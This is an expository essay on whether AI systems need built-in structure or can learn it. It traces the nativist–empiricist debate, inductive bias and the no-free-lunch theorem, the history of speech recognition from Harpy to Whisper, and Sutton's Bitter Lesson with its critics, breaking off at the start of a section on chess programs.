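# Built-in structure or learning: can simple learning principles replace hand-engineered solutions in intelligent systems?

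## What it means for structure to be built in or learned

Intelligent systems, whether animals or computer programs, owe their abilities partly to structure they have from the start and partly to what they learn from experience. Two disputes concern how much each contributes. In artificial intelligence (AI), the dispute is about method. Engineers spent decades writing their own knowledge of speech, chess or grammar into programs, and general methods that learn from data have since displaced much of that work. In psychology, linguistics and neuroscience, the dispute is about where the mind's structure comes from, and it goes back at least to Plato. Nativists hold that much of this structure is present independently of learning and is often specific to a domain, such as language or physical objects. Empiricists hold that a mind acquires most of its structure from experience, through a few general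 learning mechanisms. Long (2024) notes in *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence* that their argument was historically about humans and animals, and that recent progress has extended it to the construction of machines.

### Two questions

Engineers ask whether people must write the solution to a task into a machine or whether the machine can extract one from data, while nativists and empiricists ask what an animal has before any relevant experience. One way to investigate this in animals is to raise them in isolation. The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised squirrels away from other squirrels and without solid objects to handle. When he gave them nuts, they performed the species' whole routine of digging, covering and patting, even on a floor too hard to dig. Margolis and Laurence, in *In Defense of Nativism*, count this as extremely good evidence against a general-purpose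 learning mechanism for that behaviour, since the squirrels had never seen it.

A machine may learn what an animal has innately, so what is innate in animals does not settle what must be built into machines. Alan Turing came close to inferring one from the other in 1950, when he proposed to program a child's mind and then educate it, and hoped that the child's brain held so little mechanism that the programming would be easy. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a young ibex on a cliff, which would repeatedly risk its life if it had to learn to climb by trial and error. A robot could learn to walk from experience, even if its makers might prefer to ship it already able to walk.

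A machine's success at learning also does not show how children learn, because the machine may have learned from very different data. King (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Rationalist-Empiricist Debate*, estimates that a child is exposed to about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a year, while a language model's training text contains around 300 billion and rising. A child would need 30,000 years to hear that much language. A machine's success can, however, refute the claim that no general learner could acquire an ability from a certain body of evidence, if the machine acquires it from that same evidence. Even then, children may acquire the ability in a different way.

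### Nativists and empiricists

Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), asked his readers to suppose the mind "white paper, void of all characters", and held that experience supplies all its ideas. Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, points out that Locke still took inborn faculties such as memory for granted, and that David Hume similarly relied on an inborn imagination. The behaviourists of the twentieth century assumed less about the mind. They tried to explain behaviour by association and conditioning, and radical behaviourists refused to theorise about inner representations at all.

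Noam Chomsky's 1959 review of *Verbal Behavior*, by the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, revived nativism. Chomsky argued that children could not acquire language as they do without an innate "language acquisition device", chiefly because what they hear contains too little evidence for the grammar they end up with. Expansive versions of the theory gave the device potentially hundreds of principles and adjustable parameters specific to grammar, but since the early 1990s Chomsky has tried to reduce the list to perhaps one operation, Merge, which joins structured representations.

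Other nativists' views vary just as widely. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nearly all concepts expressed by single words are innate, including CARBURETOR. Rule and Piantadosi (2025) set out to refute this position in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*. Advocates of "massive modularity" divide the mind into many task-specific modules, each an adaptation to a problem our ancestors faced. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke posits six systems of "core knowledge", for objects, agents, social beings, number, places and forms. In *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, Cain finds problems with both extremes. He argues that an animal that had to learn everything would learn some things too late to survive, and that a mind made up of modules for life on the African savannah is hard to reconcile with the fact that people live in the Arctic.

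The psychologist Jeffrey Elman is usually listed among the empiricists, but he asked what exactly is supposed to be innate. *Rethinking Innateness* (Elman et al., 1996) distinguishes three kinds of constraint on development. Representational constraints fix knowledge itself, which in a brain would mean fixing the detailed pattern of connections in the cortex. Architectural constraints govern the general layout, such as the layering of a region or which regions connect to each other. Timing constraints govern when developmental events happen. Elman (1999) called an outcome innate if constraints at one or more of these levels shape it significantly, given the inputs an animal can expect from its environment. Elman and his colleagues accepted that representational constraints, the strongest form of nativism, were plausible in theory, but thought the neurobiological evidence was against them.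 Their position still allows for a lot of innate structure, which is hard to reconcile with Marcus's description of Elman's view as close to a "blank slate".

All these parties accept some innate structure and some learning. The philosopher W. V. Quine, an empiricist, remarked that the behaviourist is "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms". Chomsky wrote in 1975 that no rational person denies innate structure. Something has to explain why children learn from their surroundings and rocks do not. Margolis and Laurence therefore locate the disagreement in what they call the acquisition base, the set of psychological systems that acquire others and are not themselves learned. Empiricists posit a few such systems, each of which works across many domains, and nativists add many specialised ones. On this account nativism is as much a theory of learning as empiricism is. A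 nativist about faces, for example, thinks that people learn new faces with a system that does not handle other objects. Domain-specificity comes in degrees. Buckner's example of the specific end is a mechanism that responds only to flies and controls only the darting of a tongue, while a memory that can store anything is at the general end.

### Neural networks and their training

Most of the systems in the modern dispute are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. If the bottom layer receives the pixels of a photograph, the top layer might output one score for "cat" and one for "dog",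 but these scores are useless when the weights are random.

Gradient descent improves a network's weights step by step. The simplest example is a network with one weight *w* that outputs *w* times its input, trained on an example with input 2 and correct output 6. At *w* = 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error at that point, found by calculus, is −16, so raising *w* would reduce the error. Raising *w* by 0.05 times the size of the slope takes it to 1.8 and reduces the squared error to 5.76, and further steps bring *w* towards 3. A real network has millions or billions of weights, and the training program computes a slope for each of them (together, the gradient), moves all of them a little and goes on to the next batch of examples.

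The error signal can come from several sources. In supervised learning, people supply the correct outputs. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, estimated in a lecture that this covered about 95% of applications, according to Vodrahalli's notes, *The Power and Limits of Deep Learning and AI* (2017). In self-supervised learning, the training program hides part of the data and the network predicts it from the rest, so nobody has to label the data. Language models learn mostly this way, by predicting the next token of a text. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a reward, such as a point for winning a game, instead of a correct output. It then adjusts its weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

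Most language models today are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention then updates each position with information from other positions, in proportions that the network computes from the tokens' content. The network learns during training which words are relevant to each other, rather than having this built into the design.

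People make many decisions before a network is trained, including the number of layers, what the inputs and outputs represent, and the learning rule. Rule and Piantadosi argue that a network's design fixes the whole space of possible weight settings in advance, and that learning only selects a point in that space.

### Marcus's formula and the debate with LeCun

Marcus, a psychologist and a prominent critic of purely data-driven AI, proposed a way to keep track of such decisions. He wrote

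cognition = *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*)

where *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate representational formats, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. A rule for adjusting weights belongs under *a*. Whether a system encodes a scene as pixels or as a list of objects is a matter of *r*, and a built-in expectation that objects go on existing when out of sight would count as *k*. By "innate" Marcus means acquired independently of learning, and he applies the word to machines and animals alike. A true blank slate would set *k* and *r* to zero and *a* to some minimal value, such as a single operation that adjusts weights in response to reward, and leave the rest to *e*.

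Nobody can put numbers to these variables, and *f* is unspecified, so the formula is really a checklist, though a useful one. It is less fair as a description of empiricism, and Buckner objects that it attributes to empiricists a position almost none of them held. An empiricist who wants few innate ideas can still want a rich set of algorithms (*a*), provided they are general.

On 5 October 2017 Marcus and LeCun debated the matter at New York University. The NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness put the question as *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?* and drew the parallel with nativists and empiricists in its announcement. Marcus brought a list of ten candidates for innate machinery:

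- representations of objects
- structured, algebraic representations
- operations over variables
- a distinction between types and tokens (between dogs in general and this dog)
- the means to represent sets, places, paths and trajectories, obstacles, and individuals that persist over time
- some representation of what objects afford, that is, what one can do with them
- spatiotemporal contiguity
- causality
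- translational invariance (recognising a thing wherever it appears)
- a capacity for cost-benefit analysis

The moderator, the philosopher David Chalmers, pressed LeCun on Marcus's list. According to Marcus, LeCun answered that none of the ten items had to be innate in a machine, and offered no alternatives. Marcus later thought the list was too short because he had left out time. He also conceded that his positive case was the weaker half of his argument, because nobody had searched systematically for the kinds of innate knowledge that help across many problems.

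LeCun's answer seems to conflict with his earlier work. His best-known invention, the convolutional network, builds in the ninth item on the list, and in 1989 he wrote that generalisation improves as the amount of built-in knowledge increases. He clarified his view in a February 2018 discussion with the Stanford linguist and computer scientist Christopher Manning. Abigail See (2018), in *Deep learning structure and innate priors*, reports that Manning called structure a "necessary good" because it lets a system learn more from less data, while LeCun called it a "necessary evil" because any assumption is wrong for some of the data. LeCun thought that a network without the convolutional constraint would work just as well but take longer to train. If so, his positions are consistent, because built-in structure can help a great deal at a fixed amount of data and training and still be unnecessary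 when there is more of both. A good part of the disagreement over what machines "need" comes from not stating how much data and training they are assumed to have.

### Inductive bias

Convolution also shows precisely what it means to build structure in. In a fully connected layer that turns an image of 32 by 32 pixels into another of the same size, each of the 1,024 output values depends on all 1,024 inputs through its own weights, so the layer has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights. (This leaves out biases, the constants that units usually add to their sums.) A convolutional layer instead slides a small window across the image and applies the same weights at every position, so with a single window of 3 by 3 pixels it has 9 weights.

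A fully connected layer can compute anything this convolution computes if its weights outside each window are zero and the remaining ones repeat, but the convolution can't compute most of what a fully connected layer can. The designer has imposed this restriction based on two assumptions about images: that what matters at a point lies close by, and that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere. When the assumptions hold, nine weights trained to detect a vertical edge in one corner can detect it across the whole image, whereas a fully connected layer would have to learn the edge again in each place.

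A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over another when both fit the data. A network without convolution still has an inductive bias, because gradient descent settles on only some of the weight settings that fit the training data. No learner can do without one, and *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) shows why with an example about bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, so there are eight kinds of bowl. A rule labels each kind as tasty or not tasty, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Suppose a learner has tried six kinds and found none of them tasty. Either of the other two could be tasty or not, so four rules still fit everything the learner has seen.

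The six observations don't favour any of the four rules. A learner that predicts the last two bowls will also be nasty is assuming that the pattern continues, which is sensible, but that assumption doesn't come from the observations. Whichever pair of predictions a learner makes, it gets both bowls right under one rule, exactly one right under two rules, and both wrong under the remaining rule, so every learner is wrong half the time on average across the four rules.

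### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert generalised this count in the 1990s. Under his no-free-lunch theorem, every learning algorithm for yes-or-no problems of this kind has an expected error of one half on cases outside its training data, averaged uniformly over all possible problems. For example, the standard procedure of cross-validation, which tests several candidate methods on held-out data and keeps the best, does no better on this average than anti-cross-validation, which keeps the worst.

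Marcus cites the theorem as showing that *a* cannot literally be zero and that different algorithms suit different problems. The claim about *a* is right. The second claim needs more care, because the theorem's result depends on weighting all problems equally. This weighting assumes that the label of an unseen case is a coin toss however many cases one has seen, which, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe, amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that algorithms are equally good in the real world. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, does not claim that they are, or that the uniform distribution describes the world. But he insists that pointing out that the world is not uniform is no defence of a particular algorithm, because the algorithm's bias has to match the way in which the world is not uniform.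 Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert never justified the uniform average. They keep a weaker conclusion, which needs no average, that for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that, contrary to what a nativist might hope, different domains do not each need their own bias. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that outputs them. Almost all random strings are incompressible by this measure, and at most about one in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more. Real data sets are highly compressible, and neural networks seem to be biased towards compressible data. The researchers rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks,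 which have no spatial structure, into images and gave them to convolutional networks designed for photographs. The networks still generalised, and the mathematical guarantees that the researchers derived from compressibility accounted for most of their performance. Even language models with random, untrained weights were more likely to generate simple sequences than complicated ones.

Learning requires some bias, but that bias can be as general as a preference for simplicity, so the need for it is not evidence for either nativism or empiricism. How strong and specific the bias must be depends on the task and the amount of data, and only experiments can settle that. People still supply much of the bias in practical machine learning. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that someone has chosen for the problem. Goldblum and colleagues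 automated part of that choice with a program that used cross-validation to select among many learning algorithms, with little loss from overfitting, although people had designed those algorithms.

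## Speech recognition and the general lesson Sutton drew

Speech recognition was one of the first parts of AI in which learned models displaced expert-written rules, a change that took about forty years. *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, uses it as one of four main examples. Sutton argued that general methods that use a lot of computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge.

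Speech recognition is hard because people pronounce the same word differently each time and leave no gaps between words. A recogniser that can't distinguish "till" from "tell", or "rings" from "brings" later in the same phrase, has four possible phrases to choose from. With twenty such ambiguities, it has more than a million. The systems of the early 1970s narrowed the choice using knowledge of English that their builders wrote down.

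### The DARPA programme

In 1971 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began a five-year programme on speech understanding. Its goal was a system that could, by 1976, accept connected speech (speech without pauses between words) from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a highly artificial grammar. The system was to misinterpret fewer than 10% of sentences and use about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech. The planners gave this a "moderate chance of success".

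Carnegie Mellon University's main entry, Hearsay-II, was a collection of independent programs, each with one kind of expertise. Some classified stretches of sound, some proposed words, and others applied the grammar. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, describe how these programs wrote their guesses, with ratings, into a shared database called the blackboard, where other programs could extend or reject them. One test question, put to a database of research papers, was "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" Once the system had settled on "and Feldman" at the end of the question, the grammar allowed 100 words before it. A comparison with the sound eliminated 76, and "Feigenbaum" had the highest rating among the remaining 24. The system then worked backwards from "Feigenbaum" in the same way.

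The firm Bolt Beranek and Newman built HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), which answered questions about travel plans and had a broadly similar design. The company SDC built a fourth system.

Harpy, also from Carnegie Mellon, used much of the same knowledge as Hearsay-II but combined it in advance. A program first turned the grammar into a network of words in which every path was a permitted sentence. It then replaced each word with a small graph of its possible pronunciations and applied rules for how sounds change where two words meet. For the 1,011-word task, the resulting network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile. To recognise a sentence, Harpy moved through the sound from start to finish and looked for the path that matched it best. At each step it kept only the best path so far and any others that scored nearly as well. With this technique, called beam search, it typically had to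 match only about 3% of the nodes.

The official results from September 1976 were:

| System | Sentences misinterpreted | Million instructions per second of speech | Branching factor | Test sentences | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 5% | 28 | 33 | 184 | 5 |
| Hearsay-II | 9% or 26% | 85 | 33 or 46 | 22 | 1 |
| HWIM | 56% | 500 | 196 | 124 | 3 |
| SDC | 76% | 92 | 105 | 54 | 1 |

The branching factor is the average number of words that the grammar allows next. Hearsay-II has two figures because its builders tested it with two grammars. HWIM's task was much harder than Harpy's by this measure, so comparing HWIM's 56% with Harpy's 5% is not fair. Hearsay-II's 9% is two sentences out of 22. But Harpy and Hearsay-II faced the same task and test data, and Harpy was more accurate and faster. Harpy was also the only system that clearly met the targets.

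Erman and colleagues, who had built Hearsay-II, offered three reasons for Harpy's accuracy. First, its compiled network made searching so efficient that Harpy could keep unpromising paths open for longer, so it seldom discarded the right one. Second, it had better rules for the junctions between words, which Erman and colleagues attributed to accident. Third, its builders had debugged and tuned it far more, partly because test runs took less computation.

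### The statistical approach at IBM

A group at IBM under Frederick Jelinek worked outside the programme and wanted to rely much less on a narrow task and a strict grammar. Jelinek had previously led a group in information theory at Cornell, as he recalled in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), and he treated recognition as a problem of probability. Given a sound *A*, the recogniser should choose the string of words *W* that is most probable given that sound. By Bayes' theorem,

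*P*(*W*|*A*) = *P*(*A*|*W*) *P*(*W*) / *P*(*A*)

*P*(*A*) is the same for every candidate, so the recogniser can ignore it and look for the *W* that maximises *P*(*A*|*W*)*P*(*W*). The first factor is the probability of the sound if the speaker said *W*. The second is the probability that a speaker would say *W* at all, and Jelinek calls the mechanism that supplies it the language model. This model multiplies the probabilities of each word given its history, meaning all the words before it. Most long word sequences never occur twice, however much text one collects, so the designer has to treat some histories as equivalent, for example all those that end in the same two words. A computer can then estimate the probabilities by counting.

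IBM's researchers modelled *P*(*A*|*W*) with hidden Markov models, using mathematics that Leonard Baum and colleagues had developed before speech researchers needed it, according to KubeDojo's *The Statistical Underground*. A hidden Markov model consists of states, such as the beginning, middle and end of a speech sound. At each time step, typically a hundredth of a second, the model produces a slice of sound with probabilities that depend on its current state. It then stays in that state or moves on, also with fixed probabilities. The states are called hidden because the recogniser observes only the sounds. Because a state can repeat, the same model can represent a vowel whether it is spoken slowly or quickly.

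Suppose a recogniser has already identified "I" and must decide whether the next word is "see" or "she". All the probabilities are invented. The model of "see" has a state S for the consonant and a state E for the vowel, and every slice of sound is either a hiss or a hum. S produces a hiss with probability 0.9, and E produces one with probability 0.2. The model stays in S with probability 0.6 and moves from S to E with probability 0.4. It stays in E with probability 0.7 and ends the word from E with probability 0.3.

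The recogniser hears hiss, hiss, hum. The model could have produced this by going through S, S, E or through S, E, E:

S, S, E: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0467

S, E, E: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0121

The sum, about 0.059, is the probability of this sound given "see". If the model of "she" gives 0.080, the sound alone favours "she". But suppose "see" follows "I" once in 100 times and "she" once in 10,000. Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.00059 for "see" and 0.000008 for "she", so the recogniser chooses "see", whose product is about 73 times larger.

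The same arithmetic lets the model learn. The path S, S, E accounts for about 79% of the total, so the training program counts the second hiss as 0.79 of an example for S and 0.21 of an example for E. It does this for every recording, recalculates all the probabilities from these fractional counts, and repeats. People only have to supply recordings and transcripts, so experts no longer have to do the slow work of marking where one speech sound ends and the next begins.

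People still designed much of the system. Gutierrez-Osuna's *Introduction to Speech Processing* shows how such a system would handle the phrase "ten pots". The language model proposes the words, a pronunciation dictionary turns them into speech sounds, and the system joins the Markov models of those sounds into one long model to calculate how probable the recorded audio is given those words. People supplied the dictionary, the inventory of speech sounds and the arrangement of the states. They also supplied the assumption that each slice of sound depends only on the current state, which is false of real speech. IBM's method replaced experts' judgements about probabilities with estimates from data, but kept much of their account of the units that make up speech.

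This division of labour lasted for decades. Picone's *Continuous Speech Recognition Using Hidden Markov Models* describes a progression from heuristic algorithms to detailed statistical methods since the mid-1970s. Carnegie Mellon itself was applying hidden Markov models by 1989 in Sphinx, a system that did not need tuning to each speaker. By 1996 laboratory systems could transcribe continuous speech from any speaker with about 5 to 10% of the words wrong.

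### Deep networks and what people still design

Around 2010 researchers began to use deep neural networks in speech recognition, at first only to calculate how well a slice of sound matched each state of the hidden Markov model, which they kept. This reduced word errors on recordings of telephone conversations by about a third. Later networks did without the states, the dictionary and the inventory of speech sounds, and learned to turn sound directly into letters or pieces of words. OpenAI's Whisper (2022) is a transformer trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet. It estimates *P*(*W*|*A*) directly, so it has no separate language model, though the part that writes the text learns which words tend to follow which.

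Some systems from 2025 again handle sound and language in separate parts, but both parts are learned. Voxtral, from the French company Mistral, feeds the output of an audio network into a large language model already trained on text. It therefore learns which words are likely mostly from writing rather than from transcribed speech.

Whisper receives sound as a spectrogram, a kind of picture with time along one axis and pitch along the other. A fixed program makes the spectrogram by cutting the raw recording into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds, one every 10 milliseconds, and measuring the strength of the sound in 80 frequency bands. The bands are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, following a scale that psychologists derived in the 1930s from listeners' judgements of pitch. The program then takes logarithms, since hearing responds to ratios of loudness. This process reduces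 one second of sound from 16,000 numbers to 8,000, and the network never receives the information that is discarded.

Spectrograms are convenient for speech recognition but not necessary. Facebook's wav2vec 2.0 (2020) used self-supervised learning on the raw waveform, and in 2025 Meta used a larger version in a system that covers more than 1,600 languages. However, wav2vec 2.0's first layers are convolutions, so some structure is still built in.

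### Sutton's argument

Sutton bases his argument on the cost of a unit of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Yet most researchers, he says, work as if the computation available to them were constant. If it were, he accepts, building in human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a system. But "over a slightly longer time than a typical research project" far more computation becomes available, and a method that can use it overtakes one that can't.

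He supports this with four historical observations:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term and is satisfying to the researcher.
3. In the long run it reaches a plateau and even holds back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

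Search here means trying out many possibilities, such as moves in a game or paths through a network. Besides speech, Sutton's examples are chess, Go and computer vision. He argues that built-in knowledge holds progress back, even though one could in principle add computation later, because researchers have limited time and become attached to their approach, and because the knowledge complicates a system in ways that make it harder to scale.

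Sutton concludes that people should build in only the "meta-methods" that can discover what the world is like, and leave the discoveries to the machine. He names space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries as things not to build in, several of which are also on Marcus's list of candidates for innate machinery. This conclusion goes well beyond the four observations. Search beat hand-written chess knowledge, but that doesn't show that a machine should have to discover space for itself. Sutton also argues that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that any simple account of them will therefore be wrong. That may be true of objects and agents, but it is less convincing for symmetries, which are often simple and exact. Sutton himself notes that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain kinds of invariance.

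### Harpy and Sutton's account of the competition

Sutton describes the DARPA programme as a contest between systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract and newer statistical systems that used hidden Markov models and did much more computation. He writes that the statistical systems won, but the winner, Harpy, was not a hidden Markov model in the usual sense. Bruce Lowerre, who built it, states in his thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), that he represented its knowledge as a network of states without transition probabilities. Harpy did learn partly from data, through semi-automatic techniques for obtaining pronunciations and acoustic templates of speech sounds, but people wrote the grammar and the rules for word junctions.

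Harpy also won with less computation. For each second of speech, it needed a third as many instructions as Hearsay-II and about an eighteenth as many as HWIM.

A better match for Sutton's description is Dragon, which James Baker demonstrated at Carnegie Mellon in April 1974. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy calls it the first connected-speech system to use a Markov model. Dragon searched all possible paths through its network. Over a range of tasks, it got 51% of sentences wrong, against 69% for the knowledge-based Hearsay-I, but ran 5 to 10 times more slowly. Here a more general method did beat a knowledge-based one by doing more computation. Lowerre then compared the two systems to see which design choices mattered, kept Dragon's single network, and replaced the complete search with beam search and other shortcuts. The resulting system, Harpy, descends from both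 of the approaches Sutton contrasts. Reddy drew almost the opposite lesson from the programme, calling it one of the few examples in AI where more knowledge made a system both faster and more accurate.

Harpy still supports Sutton in one respect. It beat Hearsay-II, which had very similar knowledge, because it could search more of the possibilities, and it could do so because its builders gave up Hearsay-II's elaborate reasoning about which guess to pursue next. Erman and colleagues doubted that a single network could absorb more complex kinds of knowledge and predicted that designers would increasingly choose Hearsay-II's approach, but speech recognition went the other way. They had noted a possible answer to their own doubts, that falling costs of memory and processing would make larger networks feasible. Sutton's essay relied on the same premise decades later.

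The record after 1976 fits his fourth observation well. Hidden Markov models replaced rules, deep networks replaced most of the hidden Markov models, and at each step people specified less about speech. His third observation is harder to check, because work on Hearsay-II stopped before anyone found out where its performance would plateau. Its builders assembled the final configuration in August 1976, and work stopped at the end of that year because the programme was over.

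Sutton's premise also leaves out data. Processors get cheaper even if nobody works on speech, but people have to make transcribed recordings. A laboratory in 1976 with enough computing power to train Whisper would still have lacked the 680,000 hours of transcribed audio used to train it.

### Replies from Brooks and Nielsen

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that the human work has moved rather than disappeared. People still design the architecture for each problem, assemble the training sets, and encode in the labels what they want the system to learn. Brooks calls ignoring this work "sleight of hand". His example is a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red, and they recognise red in any light.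 Brooks argues that teaching a network this with a special set of training images builds in knowledge just as much as programming it would.

He is right that the work moved. OpenAI's researchers, for example, wrote filters to remove machine-made transcripts from Whisper's training data, because a network trained on them would have picked up other programs' quirks. But the new work applies more widely than the old. The transformer works for speech, text and images with fairly small changes, while Harpy's junction rules were useless outside speech. The labels differ too. An expert who marks the boundaries of speech sounds is writing down a theory of speech, while someone who subtitles a video is not, and a network may extract knowledge from a million such videos that no expert could have stated. A commenter on Brooks's essay suggested asking whether the built-in knowledge rules out wrong solutions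 without also ruling out right ones, which seems a better test than the amount of human work.

Brooks also objects that solutions should be compared by all the resources they use, including energy and human ingenuity. He notes that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, is slowing down, and that self-driving cars need about 2,500 watts for computation while a human brain needs 20. The scientist and writer Michael Nielsen agrees that Moore's law will gradually weaken, but guesses that the amount of computation a given sum of money buys may still grow by a factor of a million or more over a few decades, partly through specialised chips. If so, Sutton's premise would still hold after Moore's law in its strict form had ended.

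Nielsen has a different objection, that "ultimately" could mean 5 years or 100. He points to Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 by combining enormous search with a great deal of expert chess knowledge. He guesses, without claiming evidence, that a program that learned chess from nothing would have lost badly to it at the time. Sutton's essay does suggest a timescale, slightly longer than a research project, but his own account of speech doesn't support it, since he says statistics and computation came to dominate language processing "gradually over decades". A researcher who followed the lesson in 1976 and trained a deep network would have had nothing to show for it for about thirty years, so building Harpy was the better decision, even though nothing like it is in use today.

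Sutton's examples may also be a biased selection. Nielsen notes that nobody trains a network to be a pocket calculator or an operating system, and that better algorithms from human understanding have contributed far more than faster hardware to factoring large numbers. He thinks that dismissing these as not AI problems defines AI as whatever people failed to program by hand. Language models have since learned to write conventional software, which weakens his software examples somewhat, although what they write is still symbolic code. Nielsen also quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who says the lesson applies more where knowledge of the domain "is weak or hard to express mathematically". Speech fits this description because people recognise words without knowing how they do it, so the rules of the 1970s were partly guesses. In lattice quantum chromodynamics, a method for calculating the behaviour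 of quarks, physicists know the symmetries exactly, and networks with those symmetries built in succeed where ordinary ones are close to hopeless.

### Sutton and Brooks in 2025 and 2026

Sutton disagrees with the many people who have used *The Bitter Lesson* to justify ever larger language models. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether these models are a case of the lesson. Sutton replied that they clearly use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", since they learn from what people have written. He takes this as a reason to expect that systems that learn from their own experience will overtake them, which would be one more instance of the lesson. Brooks had said much the same about learning systems in general, that human knowledge gets into them through their data.

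Patel objected that one could start from a language model and then let it learn from experience, as developers had done with the models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a machine can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world. He conceded that starting with human knowledge doesn't have to be bad in principle, but said that in practice it has always turned out badly because people get locked into it. This is the weakest part of his case, because it rests on the psychology of researchers, and Harpy's builders borrowed from both a knowledge-based system and a statistical one without getting locked into either. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel said that he expects language models to reach artificial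 general intelligence first and then build successors of the kind Sutton wants.

Two of Sutton's other remarks in the interview bring him closer to his critics. He said that when networks generalise well, it is because researchers have tried things until they found a representation that works, and that nothing in gradient descent ensures good generalisation. Brooks had made a very similar point about architectures. Sutton also described the lesson much more cautiously than he had in the essay, calling it an empirical observation about 70 years of history that "doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years".

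Sutton also said that supervised learning does not happen in nature, and that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. The squirrel is an awkward choice as evidence about what a machine needs, because Eibl-Eibesfeldt's squirrels buried nuts without having learned to.

In July 2026 Sutton left Keen, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, says the lab aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, the figure Brooks had cited for the brain. At a conference in Shanghai that month, Sutton repeated that designers should not build in knowledge even of three-dimensional space or the laws of physics, because these are details of one particular world. 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, reports that Sutton could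 not yet fully implement his proposed design and thought general intelligence might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

By October 2026, Sutton was crediting language models with roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to the summary of Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about Oak Lab. He and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so a system's approximations go out of date unless it keeps learning. The usual obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns something new loses what it knew before, but Sutton considers this "totally curable".

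Brooks no longer disputes how well learning has done. In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, Brooks (2026) credits neural networks and reinforcement learning with "tremendous success after success". He compares them to steam power, which transformed one industry after another for about two hundred years but turned out to be the wrong technology for aeroplanes. He argues that current learning methods may reach a similar limit, and that people should work on successors now because new technologies take decades to become practical. Sutton is doing this, but he is sure the successor will be a better way of learning, whereas Brooks thinks it may not be machine learning at all. Brooks says he does not know when current methods will reach their limit, so Nielsen's complaint about "ultimately" applies to him as well.

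## Chess and Go: what was removed and what stayed built in

It is easier to see how much a piece of human knowledge contributed in chess and Go, two more of Sutton's examples, than in speech recognition, because matches measure a program's strength and designers removed the knowledge in stages. The table covers IBM's Deep Blue and four systems from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London.

| Program | What designers took out | What they still supplied |
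|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | (starting point) | Hand-written evaluation, chess-specific search rules, opening book |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Hand-written evaluation | Human games, some hand-written features, rules and symmetries of Go, tree search, convolution |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games, hand-written features | Rules and symmetries of Go, tree search, convolution |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Symmetries, tuning for each game | Rules, board encoding, tree search, convolution |
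| MuZero (2019) | Rules within the search | Legal moves in the current position, board encoding, tree search, convolution |

### Deep Blue's evaluation and search

Deep Blue, which played Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined an evaluation function with a search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the parts of such a program, using as its example Stockfish, an open-source program that won the 2016 computer championship. According to the paper, Deep Blue had most of the same parts.

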